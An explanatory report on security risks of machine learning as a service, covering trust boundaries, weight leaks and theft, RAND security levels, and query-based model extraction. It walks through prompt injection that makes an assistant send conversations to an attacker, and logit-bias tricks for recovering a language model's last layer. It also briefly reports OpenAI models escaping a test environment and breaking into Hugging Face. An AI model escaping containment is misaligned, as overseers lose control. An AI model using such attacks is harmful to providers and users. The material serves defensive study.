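# Security risks of machine learning as a service

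## Who builds, hosts and uses a model, and what each can lose

Machine learning as a service means selling access to machine-learning models over the internet. A company trains a model, runs it in its own data centres and charges other organisations to use it. The large cloud companies already rented out storage, computing and software, and then added machine learning (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024, *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly reach people the same way. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that few organisations have the specialised chips, data and engineers needed to train and run one.

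The provider is the company that runs the model. The customer is whoever uses the model or supplies data to have one trained. Most of the security problems arise because the provider holds the customer's data and the customer has access to a model that the provider spent a great deal to build.

### How a model is made

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To build software that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, someone collects photographs X and their labels Y. A training program runs the photographs through the function, compares the answers with the labels, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, write the goal of training as F(ω, X) ≈ Y, where F is the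 model and ω stands for the weights. If training goes well, F also gives the right answer for photographs that were not used in training.

Training a language model works in much the same way, with text instead of photographs. The input is a passage, and the "label" is the word or piece of a word that comes next. Each such word or piece is called a token, and providers usually bill by the token.

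After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has that file and some fairly standard code can run the model without having the training data or paying to train it again.

Large models usually go through two rounds of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a huge amount of general data, much of it scraped from public websites. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular job. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out that scraping lets strangers put material into the pre-training data, and that many applications use a model that a third party trained or fine-tuned and could have tampered with.

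### Three ways to get a model from someone else

Customers most commonly use a language model through an API, a programming interface. Their software sends an input over the internet and gets an output back, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Some APIs return only text, while others also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. Both customers and attackers can use these to judge how confident the model was.

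A customer can also pay someone else to train a model, in which case the customer does not see the training happen. In the older arrangement, the customer sends a dataset to a contractor and gets back a finished model. More recently, providers have offered fine-tuning APIs, where the customer uploads examples and the provider trains its own model further on them, then hosts the result.

The customer can also download a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models and datasets. The customer then runs the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send data elsewhere, but the file may come from a stranger. In a small survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said that using a hub would make them more comfortable about loading one. The respondents came through social media and direct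 outreach, so the number is only a rough guide to attitudes. There is stronger evidence that practitioners build on other people's models. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners said that they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said that they use none.

### Everyone a hospital has to trust

Suppose a hospital wants a triage assistant, software that reads an arriving patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how soon a nurse should see them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, based on survey answers from 2,203 of them. Of those using it, 85% had tools from a third-party developer, 61% had tools from the company that supplies their patient-record system, and 29% had tools developed in-house. The researchers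 judged that even the in-house tools are mostly commercial models that the hospital has adapted.

The hospital's developers rent a large language model through an intermediary that offers several providers' models under one contract. They have the provider fine-tune it on several thousand old triage notes. They write a system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before every patient's message. The software also finds relevant passages in the hospital's guidelines and on public medical websites and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A small model from a hub removes names from the text before any of it leaves the hospital's network.

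This design is simple, but it makes the hospital dependent on many people its staff have never met. The hospital will probably never learn who wrote the web pages and compiled the datasets on which the provider trained. It also relies on whoever uploaded the name-stripping model and on the hub that accepted it. The provider keeps the triage notes, receives every prompt and decides which model answers. The intermediary handles that traffic, and the hospital cannot easily tell whether it forwards requests to the model in the contract. Other customers, with whom the hospital has no contract, run requests on the same servers at the same time. Patients can also type whatever they like into the assistant.

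### Where the parties meet

A threat model describes a worry such as "someone could poison the assistant" in enough detail for people to defend against it. NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. The goals are to make a system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs, to get private information out of it or, for generative models, to get around the provider's restrictions on use. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything including the weights, to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing and can only send queries. Grosse and colleagues would add cost, since few people will mount an attack that costs more than it brings in. For the hospital, a usable threat model might describe an outsider who can edit one training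 page in ten thousand, cannot obtain the weights, has a few hundred dollars and wants the assistant to rate chest pain as minor.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies on attacking and defending hosted language models, and sorted the attackers by where they get in. They count six classes of adversary and five trust boundaries, which are places where parties with no particular reason to trust one another exchange something. The table applies their scheme to the hospital.

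| Boundary | Who can attack there | What it could look like for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and API | A user who only sends queries; a user who uploads fine-tuning data | A competitor of the provider queries the rented model in order to copy it |
| Tenant and tenant | A side-channel observer, who learns from timing and not from content | Another customer guesses the hospital's system prompt from how fast the server responds |
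| Inside the prompt | A content injector, who controls a page or document that the software retrieves; a user who overrides the instructions | A medical web page carries hidden orders to the assistant |
| Customer and provider | The provider or an intermediary | The intermediary runs a cheaper model and bills for the expensive one |
| Provider and upstream supplier | A supply-chain attacker | A dataset or pretrained model arrives with planted behaviour |

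Some attackers fit in more than one row. A side-channel observer can also sit on the network between the customer and the API and measure the size of encrypted packets. The hospital also has its own upstream boundary, because it downloaded a model from a hub.

The hospital's instructions, the patient's words and the text from the web page all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence, and Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces the distinction between them. Every other boundary has at least a machine or a contract where someone could add a check.

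Several boundaries can also fail at once. Zhou and colleagues describe a hypothetical application much like the hospital's. Instructions on an attacker's web page enter the prompt, and the software follows them and sends the conversation to the attacker's server. Meanwhile, another tenant recovers the system prompt through timing, and the intermediary swaps the model and overcounts the tokens. Researchers have studied each of these steps separately. The scenario is a good reason to distrust a defence tested at only one boundary.

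### What each party owns

The provider owns the weights, which cost far more to produce than to copy, along with the model's design details and any customised versions. It also has computing capacity that a thief could use without paying, and it has made promises about the model's behaviour, such as which requests it will refuse. The customer has its system prompt, application logic, fine-tuning examples and retrieved documents to protect, and an attacker can inflate its bill. Patients have the most personal stake, because their own words and records are at risk and they control none of the machines. A hub attracts attackers because one malicious file can reach the computers of everyone who downloads it.

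In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) argue against protecting data and models separately, because an attack on one can expose the other. Poisoned training data can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. An attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use it to recover training data. One attack does not always make another easier, and in one experiment they cite, a backdoor made later copying of the model less effective. Customers who rely on encryption can overlook the link between model and data. Encrypting the stored triage notes keeps a thief from reading them, but a model trained on the notes may still reveal information about them in its answers, as Luqman and colleagues point out for private training data in general.

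Either the provider or the customer can be the victim. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which guides security reviews at Microsoft, includes examples of both. In one, a malicious provider plants a hidden bypass in a customer's model. In another, a malicious customer finds a flaw in open-source software that the provider uses and uploads training data crafted to exploit it. Research tends to consider only one of these roles for the provider. Work on model stealing treats the provider as the victim, while work on encrypted computation assumes it might spy on customers' data. In the collection that Zhou and colleagues assembled, the provider or an intermediary is the adversary in 20 of 50 defence papers but in only 6 of 70 attack and measurement papers, and just 2 of those 6 concern providers that misreport what they serve. The collection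 is not exhaustive, but the imbalance is large. Customers have few checks that they can run alone, and no standard entitles them to more.

### How much access attackers really get

Grosse and colleagues tried to find out how often the conditions for an attack hold in working systems. They listed the access that each of the six most studied attacks requires, and asked practitioners whether a third party had that access to a project of theirs. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. The team recruited through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and Slack groups for AI practitioners. About half of the 271 participants had models in production, and 201 answered every question.

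| Attack | What the outsider needs | Participants reporting that access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: altering training data to spoil the model | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor: training in a hidden response to a trigger | Training data, and the ability to send inputs later | 4.7% |
| Evasion: altering an input so that the model errs | Inputs and outputs (black-box) | 34.6% |
| | Inputs and the model itself (white-box) | 4.1% |
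| Model stealing: copying the model by querying it | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference: deducing traits of the training data | Weights | 4.8% |

Each of the six attacks is possible in some settings, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six matter in practice. But attackers have far more opportunities for attacks that need only queries than for those that need the weights or direct access to the training data. The low figures for poisoning and backdoors understate the risk. Among the participants who kept their training data closed, fewer than half said they took none of it from public sources, and an attacker can tamper with a public source before anyone collects from it. An attacker can also put a backdoor into a pretrained model that the customer will later fine-tune, without touching the customer's data.

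Research papers often assume that an attacker can alter more training data than many companies take from public sources. Of 16 poisoning papers in a survey that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other 3 altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 fell in the 10–30% range. Among the practitioners in their study, 30.3% used no public data, 20.4% drew less than a tenth of their training data from public sources, at most 10.7% were in the 10–30% range, and up to 30.3% were above it. The public share is an upper limit on what an attacker could alter through public sources, because no attacker controls every website from which a company collects data.

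There is a similar mismatch in the number of queries. Of 40 model-stealing papers, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and 10 described attacks that needed more. Only about 12% of participants set a limit between 100 and 100,000. Limits were more often at the extremes, with 36.5% of participants allowing outsiders no queries, about 15% allowing fewer than 100, and about 15% setting no limit. An attack that works with fewer than 100 queries would therefore reach roughly 44% of the systems, compared with 29% or less for one that needs more.

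These findings probably don't carry over very far to a hospital renting a language model. The answers are self-reported and three years old, the sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The questionnaire also classed a company's clients as insiders, along with its employees. These figures count only access open to third parties, so they leave out paying clients, who are among the main suspects in a hosted service. A provider that charges by the token welcomes customers who send many queries, and an attacker who pays looks like any other customer until somebody examines the traffic.

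## Stealing the weights, and what a copy is worth

Anyone who wants a provider's model without paying for it can try to steal the weights file itself. The thief might be an employee, a customer who holds a copy, or a stranger who breaks into the provider's network. There is little public evidence about such thefts, mainly two leaks in which the developers had already given the file to outsiders and one criminal case about documents that contained no weights.

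### Two leaks and a prosecution

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within weeks someone posted them as a torrent on the message board 4chan, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. People who download a torrent pass pieces of it to one another, so deleting the file from one website does not stop it spreading. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent a takedown request to the code-sharing site GitHub, where one user's copy went offline. By then, people on 4chan were claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines.

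A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded it to Hugging Face. Testers noticed that the unfamiliar model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight less precisely so that it could run on cheaper hardware. The model was also old, and Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Even so, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's best open model at the time, in most of the early community tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

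Any provider that lets customers run its model themselves takes the risk that Mistral took. Such private deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government, according to Zhou and colleagues. If the hospital insisted on running its triage model in its own building, the provider would have to trust the hospital's staff with the file. Mistral had put a watermark, an identifying mark, in the copy that leaked. A watermark may help a company work out who leaked a file, but the company can't use it to get the file back.

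Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, US prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left the company. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a custom networking component. They would have helped someone build a data centre for training large models, but would not have let anyone run one of Google's models.

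During the same period Ding was in talks with one Chinese technology company, and he then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

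In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the trade-secret counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each of those carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit. The US has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer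 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of weights that a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that train the most capable models, had kept private. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a competent thief would stay quiet. Security specialists from the US government told RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, that the public never heard about the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of. The Washington Times (2024) relayed a story that a security official at one laboratory saw no cause for concern because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. The story reached the newspaper through several people, so it is weak evidence about that laboratory. The reasoning is poor in any case, since a government could use a stolen model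 without ever entering it in a public ranking.

### Why the file is such an unusual asset

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the main public study of the problem, focuses on weights because they combine the results of everything expensive in AI development: the data, the researchers' improvements to the training method and the computing time. It cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Both models date from 2023, and RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, so the largest models of 2026 probably cost more to train.

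The weights that all that spending produces are small enough to carry away. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, and a portable drive can hold several terabytes.

A stolen copy also works straight away. Someone who bought Ding's documents would still have needed to make chips, build a data centre, collect data and train a model, while a buyer of weights would need only machines to run them on and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many more people need to know it and an engineer can remember it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

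A company whose weights are stolen can prosecute the thief and train a better model, but it can't disable the stolen copy the way it could change a stolen password. It also can't enforce its usage rules on that copy. On a hosted service, the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts, but a thief with the weights can run the model unmonitored and train it further to remove its refusals.

### The thief's calculation

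A simple formula gives a rough idea of when theft pays:

Expected gain = p·s·C − k − q·L

C is the cost of building the model, and s is the share of that cost that a stolen copy saves the thief. The attack costs k whether or not it works, and the chance of getting a usable copy is p. The chance of being caught is q, and a thief who is caught loses L.

Suppose a company wants a model that cost $200 million to build, close to the reported figure for Gemini Ultra, and finds an employee at the provider who is willing to copy the weights. The other numbers in this example are invented. The company thinks a copy would save it 30% of the $200 million, and the employee has a 50% chance of succeeding, so the expected saving is 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 million, or $30 million. Preparing the theft costs $1 million. The conspirators also have a 50% chance of being caught, which would cost them $10 million in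 fines, legal fees, lost earnings and prison time, so the expected cost of punishment is $5 million. After subtracting both costs, they expect to gain $24 million.

| Illustrative case | What changes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Nothing | $24 million |
| Free models are nearly as good | s falls from 30% to 5% | −$1 million |
| The file is much harder to copy | p falls from 50% to 5% | −$3 million |
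| Punishment doubles | L rises from $10 million to $20 million | $19 million |
| The model cost ten times as much | C rises from $200 million to $2 billion | $294 million |

With these numbers, theft is unprofitable when s is below 6%. Doubling the punishment makes only a modest difference, because the punishment is small compared with the cost of the model. If models become more expensive while the other terms stay the same, the incentive to steal them grows almost in proportion. A provider that spends ten times as much on its next model therefore has a reason to improve its security before it finishes training.

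The formula treats the thief as one person, although the employee takes most of the risk and the company gets most of the benefit. In the starting case, the employee faces an expected loss of $5 million, while the company expects to save $30 million and spend $1 million on preparation. Any advance payment between $5 million and $29 million would leave both better off. This may be why bribery belongs on a list of technical threats. It may also be why a prison sentence that frightens an engineer doesn't deter the company. The sanctions in Ding's case do at least target the businesses tied to him.

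#### How much a copy really saves

The provider's revenue is a poor guide to s, because the thief doesn't get the provider's customers, staff or data centres. A thief who wants to compete openly has to find their own and explain where the model came from. The stolen copy also doesn't get the provider's later improvements.

Running the model also costs money, and how much depends on what the thief wants to do. RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, generating a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. A trillion tokens would cost up to $5 million, and a business serving millions of people would also need many scarce chips. The need for hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle for a would-be competitor than for a small group that wants to misuse the model.

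Free alternatives reduce s further. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by only months. A thief therefore saves only what a few months' lead over the free models is worth. multipliercg observes in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that most of the known frontier models from China are open, so nobody needs to steal those. A rival may also find it cheaper to copy a model by sending it queries or by training on its answers, neither of which requires a break-in.

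For a company that wants to save money, then, s could be quite low, and theft may often be a bad bet. It may be more worthwhile for a government. Governments may want a model for espionage or weapons research, where a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, whatever the model cost to build. They also have little to fear from foreign courts. RAND adds that k is easy to overestimate for states. They already maintain teams and hacking tools for other purposes, so one more operation costs them much less than it would a newcomer.

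### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Most are familiar from other kinds of crime. An intruder can exploit outdated software, trick an employee out of a password, attack the login system, or look for a copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure. Attackers can also go through suppliers, use wiretaps, get into the building, bribe or blackmail staff, or get an accomplice hired. A few methods are specific to AI, such as sending a prompt that makes the provider's software run the attacker's code.

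Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Attackers can also start outside the target company's own systems. The breach of the password company LastPass started with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program was missing a security fix that its maker had released more than two years earlier.

The experts then estimated how likely attackers at five levels of ability were to succeed with each attack against an average technology company with only basic security. They mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed more about governments, whose best methods are secret. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and mostly agreed that nobody knew how well the attacks specific to AI would work.

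RAND turned the results into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the laboratory adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates, basic control over who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
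| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, tightly restricted suppliers, eight layers |

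RAND's security levels don't address insiders until SL3. A laboratory could meet every requirement of SL2 and still be vulnerable to theft by an engineer like Ding, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

The limit on outgoing data can slow theft because a model's answers are short pieces of text, while its weights may fill terabytes. If the machines holding a two-terabyte model could send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying the whole file would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance. The security team would have that long to notice. But a busy service sends out a lot of text in total, and the thief can hide the copying among legitimate traffic. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and practical, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of customers.

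Many of the experts considered confidential computing the most promising next step, although it was not ready for regular use in mid-2024. It keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it, so someone who controls the surrounding machine cannot simply read the weights. RAND judged SL5 as a whole "currently not possible" and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

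These levels are informed judgements, and nobody has tested them by measuring how often attackers get through. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. One view was that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while some believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is probably most useful for finding obvious gaps at the lower levels.

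### What laboratories meet, and what the law asks

Several laboratories have promised in published policies to strengthen security as their models become more dangerous. RAND found in 2024 that these policies often named the attackers a model should be protected from, but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them.

Outsiders have to guess how far the laboratories have got since. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the laboratories do not state their level publicly, and estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated piece from the Effective Altruism Forum, also places most of them at SL2 to SL3. Neither estimate comes from an audit, and one may have influenced the other. If the estimates are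 right, many laboratories can keep out ordinary criminals but have not finished protecting themselves against their own employees, and a capable government could probably get in.

European law requires security without specifying a level. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure and report serious incidents to the authorities. The article does not mention RAND's scale or specify whether "adequate" means safe from criminals or from foreign intelligence services, so a laboratory at SL2 and a regulator who expects SL4 could both defend their reading.

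### Whether strict security slows research

People who build models have good reason to resist the higher security levels, because their research depends on trying things quickly. They lose time when they need a colleague's approval to open a file, cannot install new software, or have to carry data by hand into an isolated room. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these. Some wanted no more than a few tens of people to have access to the weights, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

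Tighter security can slow a laboratory's research. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said that it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", as Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat*. If free models trail by only a few months, a laboratory that loses a month to security procedures gives up a large part of its lead. A short lead therefore makes a laboratory less willing to slow down to protect the weights, though it also makes a stolen copy less valuable.

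Researchers seldom need the weights file. Most need to run the model, measure it or train it further, and they can do all of this through software that never exposes the weights. RAND recommends such software from SL3 upwards and argues that it greatly reduces the conflict between security and productivity. A laboratory could let hundreds of people work with a model while only a handful could copy it. Building the software takes effort, but much of that work is done only once, whereas approval forms take time every day.

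This is not enough for SL4 and SL5, which may require new hardware and new data centre designs. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. multipliercg reports that the SL5 Task Force is already building prototypes, while the laboratories' security teams look for improvements that will not slow development. Waiting until a model plainly needs SL5 would mean starting years too late, but starting now may mean paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary.

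A laboratory that considers only its own finances will probably stop around SL3, which deals with threats from employees and criminal groups. SL4 costs much more and interferes more with daily work. If a government or terrorist group used a stolen model, others would bear some of the harm, so the laboratory has too little reason to pay for protection beyond SL3. Article 55 could correct this if regulators considered harm to others when interpreting "adequate". The case for SL4 depends on how much damage a particular model could do in the wrong hands. The extra protection would be hard to justify for a model only slightly better than one anyone can download.

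## Recovering a model's parameters through its prediction interface

A customer of a hosted model can sometimes calculate its weights without access to the file that stores them. The model computes every answer from its weights, so someone who chooses the inputs and records the outputs can treat them as equations and solve for the weights. An attacker can also train a new model to imitate the answers, but this copies the original model's behaviour without revealing its weights. Exact recovery is easy for small models, but for large language models researchers have so far managed it for a single layer, and only partly.

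### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression is one of the most popular methods for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of d inputs, w is the list of d weights, b is the constant, and w·x means "multiply each input by its weight and add up". Rearranging the formula gives

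log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so only w and b are unknown. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 queries can solve for all of them, as long as no query's equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The attacker doesn't know these numbers and sends three queries.

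| Input | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The recovered numbers are off by up to 0.004 because the service rounded its probabilities to three decimals. With more decimals, the error practically disappears.

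In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this algebra to attack commercial services. They point out that the number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training set, so an attacker would need only d + 1 answers even if a company had trained its model on millions of records.

### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, have a model trained on it and then query the model online. Tramèr and colleagues first tested an attack that solves for a model's parameters algebraically, using two-class logistic regressions on their own machines. The attacks took 41 queries on average and at most 113, and the copies gave the same predictions as the originals on every input tested. At the minimum price Google then set for its rival service, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. They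 then trained models on public datasets in their own Amazon and BigML accounts and attacked them using only the ordinary interface.

| Service | Training data | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Images of handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Personal details, to predict income | Logistic regression | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Loan applicants in Germany | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
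| BigML | A survey on how people like their steak | Decision tree | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their originals on every tested input. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, copying the two logistic regressions cost 7 and 15 cents. The digits model took 650 queries because it had 64 inputs and ten possible answers, with 65 unknowns for each answer. The income model took more because Amazon sorted numerical inputs into bins before using them. The attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by changing an input gradually and noting where the output jumped.

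A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features and ends at one of many "leaves", each with an answer and a confidence score, so it doesn't give an attacker equations to solve. BigML reported the scores to five decimals, and the attackers used the answer and score together as a label for the leaf. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the label changed, which revealed the features the tree tested and the thresholds it used. In some trees, many leaves shared a label. The steak-survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 different labels, and the basic attack missed parts of it. A second version of the attack left some features blank so that BigML returned a result from partway down the tree, and the resulting copy matched the original on every tested input.

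The method also worked on small neural networks, although a solver can return a network that differs slightly from the original. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries gave a copy that agreed with it on more than 99.9% of inputs.

BigML let a model's owner charge other users for each prediction, so anyone who wanted more than 1,150 predictions from the loan model could save money by copying it first. Spammers could copy a spam filter and test their messages against it in private. An extracted model can also make it easier to recover personal data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original's training data. They estimated that reconstructing the faces through the online service would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

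### When the service returns only the answer

One defence is to stop returning probabilities. If the two-input model above answers only "yes" or "no", the attacker can no longer write down its equations, but can still look for the boundary where the answer changes. The answer changes at −0.25 on the first input when the second is held at 0, and at 0.5 on the second when the first is held at 0. The attacker can find each point by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries narrow a range about a thousandfold.

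The two points determine the boundary but not the weights. A model with w = (4, −2) and b = 1 has the same boundary and gives the same yes-or-no answers, so someone who only wants those answers doesn't need the original weights.

For two-class linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this kind of search, roughly 50 times as many as when the service returned probabilities. At Amazon's price, those queries cost only 21 cents. Another method repeatedly trained a copy and then queried the points where the copy's predictions were least certain. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs. Models with more than two classes took about 26,000 queries.

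Neural networks were harder to copy. The attack took an average of 108,200 queries per model to produce copies that agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test data, and the researchers were unsure whether it would be cheaper than paying for predictions. Withholding probabilities therefore protects complicated models more than simple ones, which gain little from it.

### The last layer of a language model

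Large language models have billions of weights and a long series of nonlinear steps, so nobody can write down d + 1 linear equations for the whole model. The last step, however, is linear. By then, the model has turned the input text into a list of numbers h, of length d, where d now stands for the model's width. It multiplies h by a matrix of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

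z = Wh

The result z contains one score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, d. For example, Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

This difference in size lets an attacker find the width. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, a width of 2, and a matrix that makes the third score the sum of the first two. One prompt might give the scores (2, 1, 3) and another (0, 4, 4). A third might give (5, −1, 4), which is 2.5 times the first list minus 0.875 times the second. However many prompts the attacker tries, every new list is a combination of the first two, so the width must be 2. In the same way, all the score lists from a model of width 4,096 are combinations of 4,096 of them.

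*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), both published in March 2024, describe attacks based on this fact. In both, the attacker collects more score lists than the model's likely width, combines them in a matrix Q and calculates its singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, every singular value after the first d would be zero. Computers round numbers, so the later values are tiny instead, and the attacker finds d by looking for the sharpest drop.

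Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose widths were known. Five results were exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they found a width of 757 instead of the published 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision.

The same calculation gives an approximate shape for W. Singular value decomposition splits Q into UΣVᵀ, and the product UΣ equals WG, where G is an unknown square matrix with d rows and d columns. The attacker cannot find G from the outputs, because a model with last layer WG and internal list G⁻¹h would produce exactly the same scores:

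(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

Real transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain steps that rule out many choices of G. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could in principle narrow G down to rotations and reflections. The computation required grows so quickly with the model's width that they tried it only on a model with 14 million weights.

### Getting scores that the API does not show

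No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias", a number that raises or lowers the score of a chosen token. Customers use this to steer the output. The hospital in the earlier example might raise the scores of its five triage categories so that the assistant always answers with one of them.

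An attacker can use it to bring unlikely tokens into view. Suppose R is the likeliest token and the attacker wants the score of an unlikely token i. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five, and the API then returns log-probabilities y for both tokens. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every score, so that amount cancels when the attacker compares the two:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

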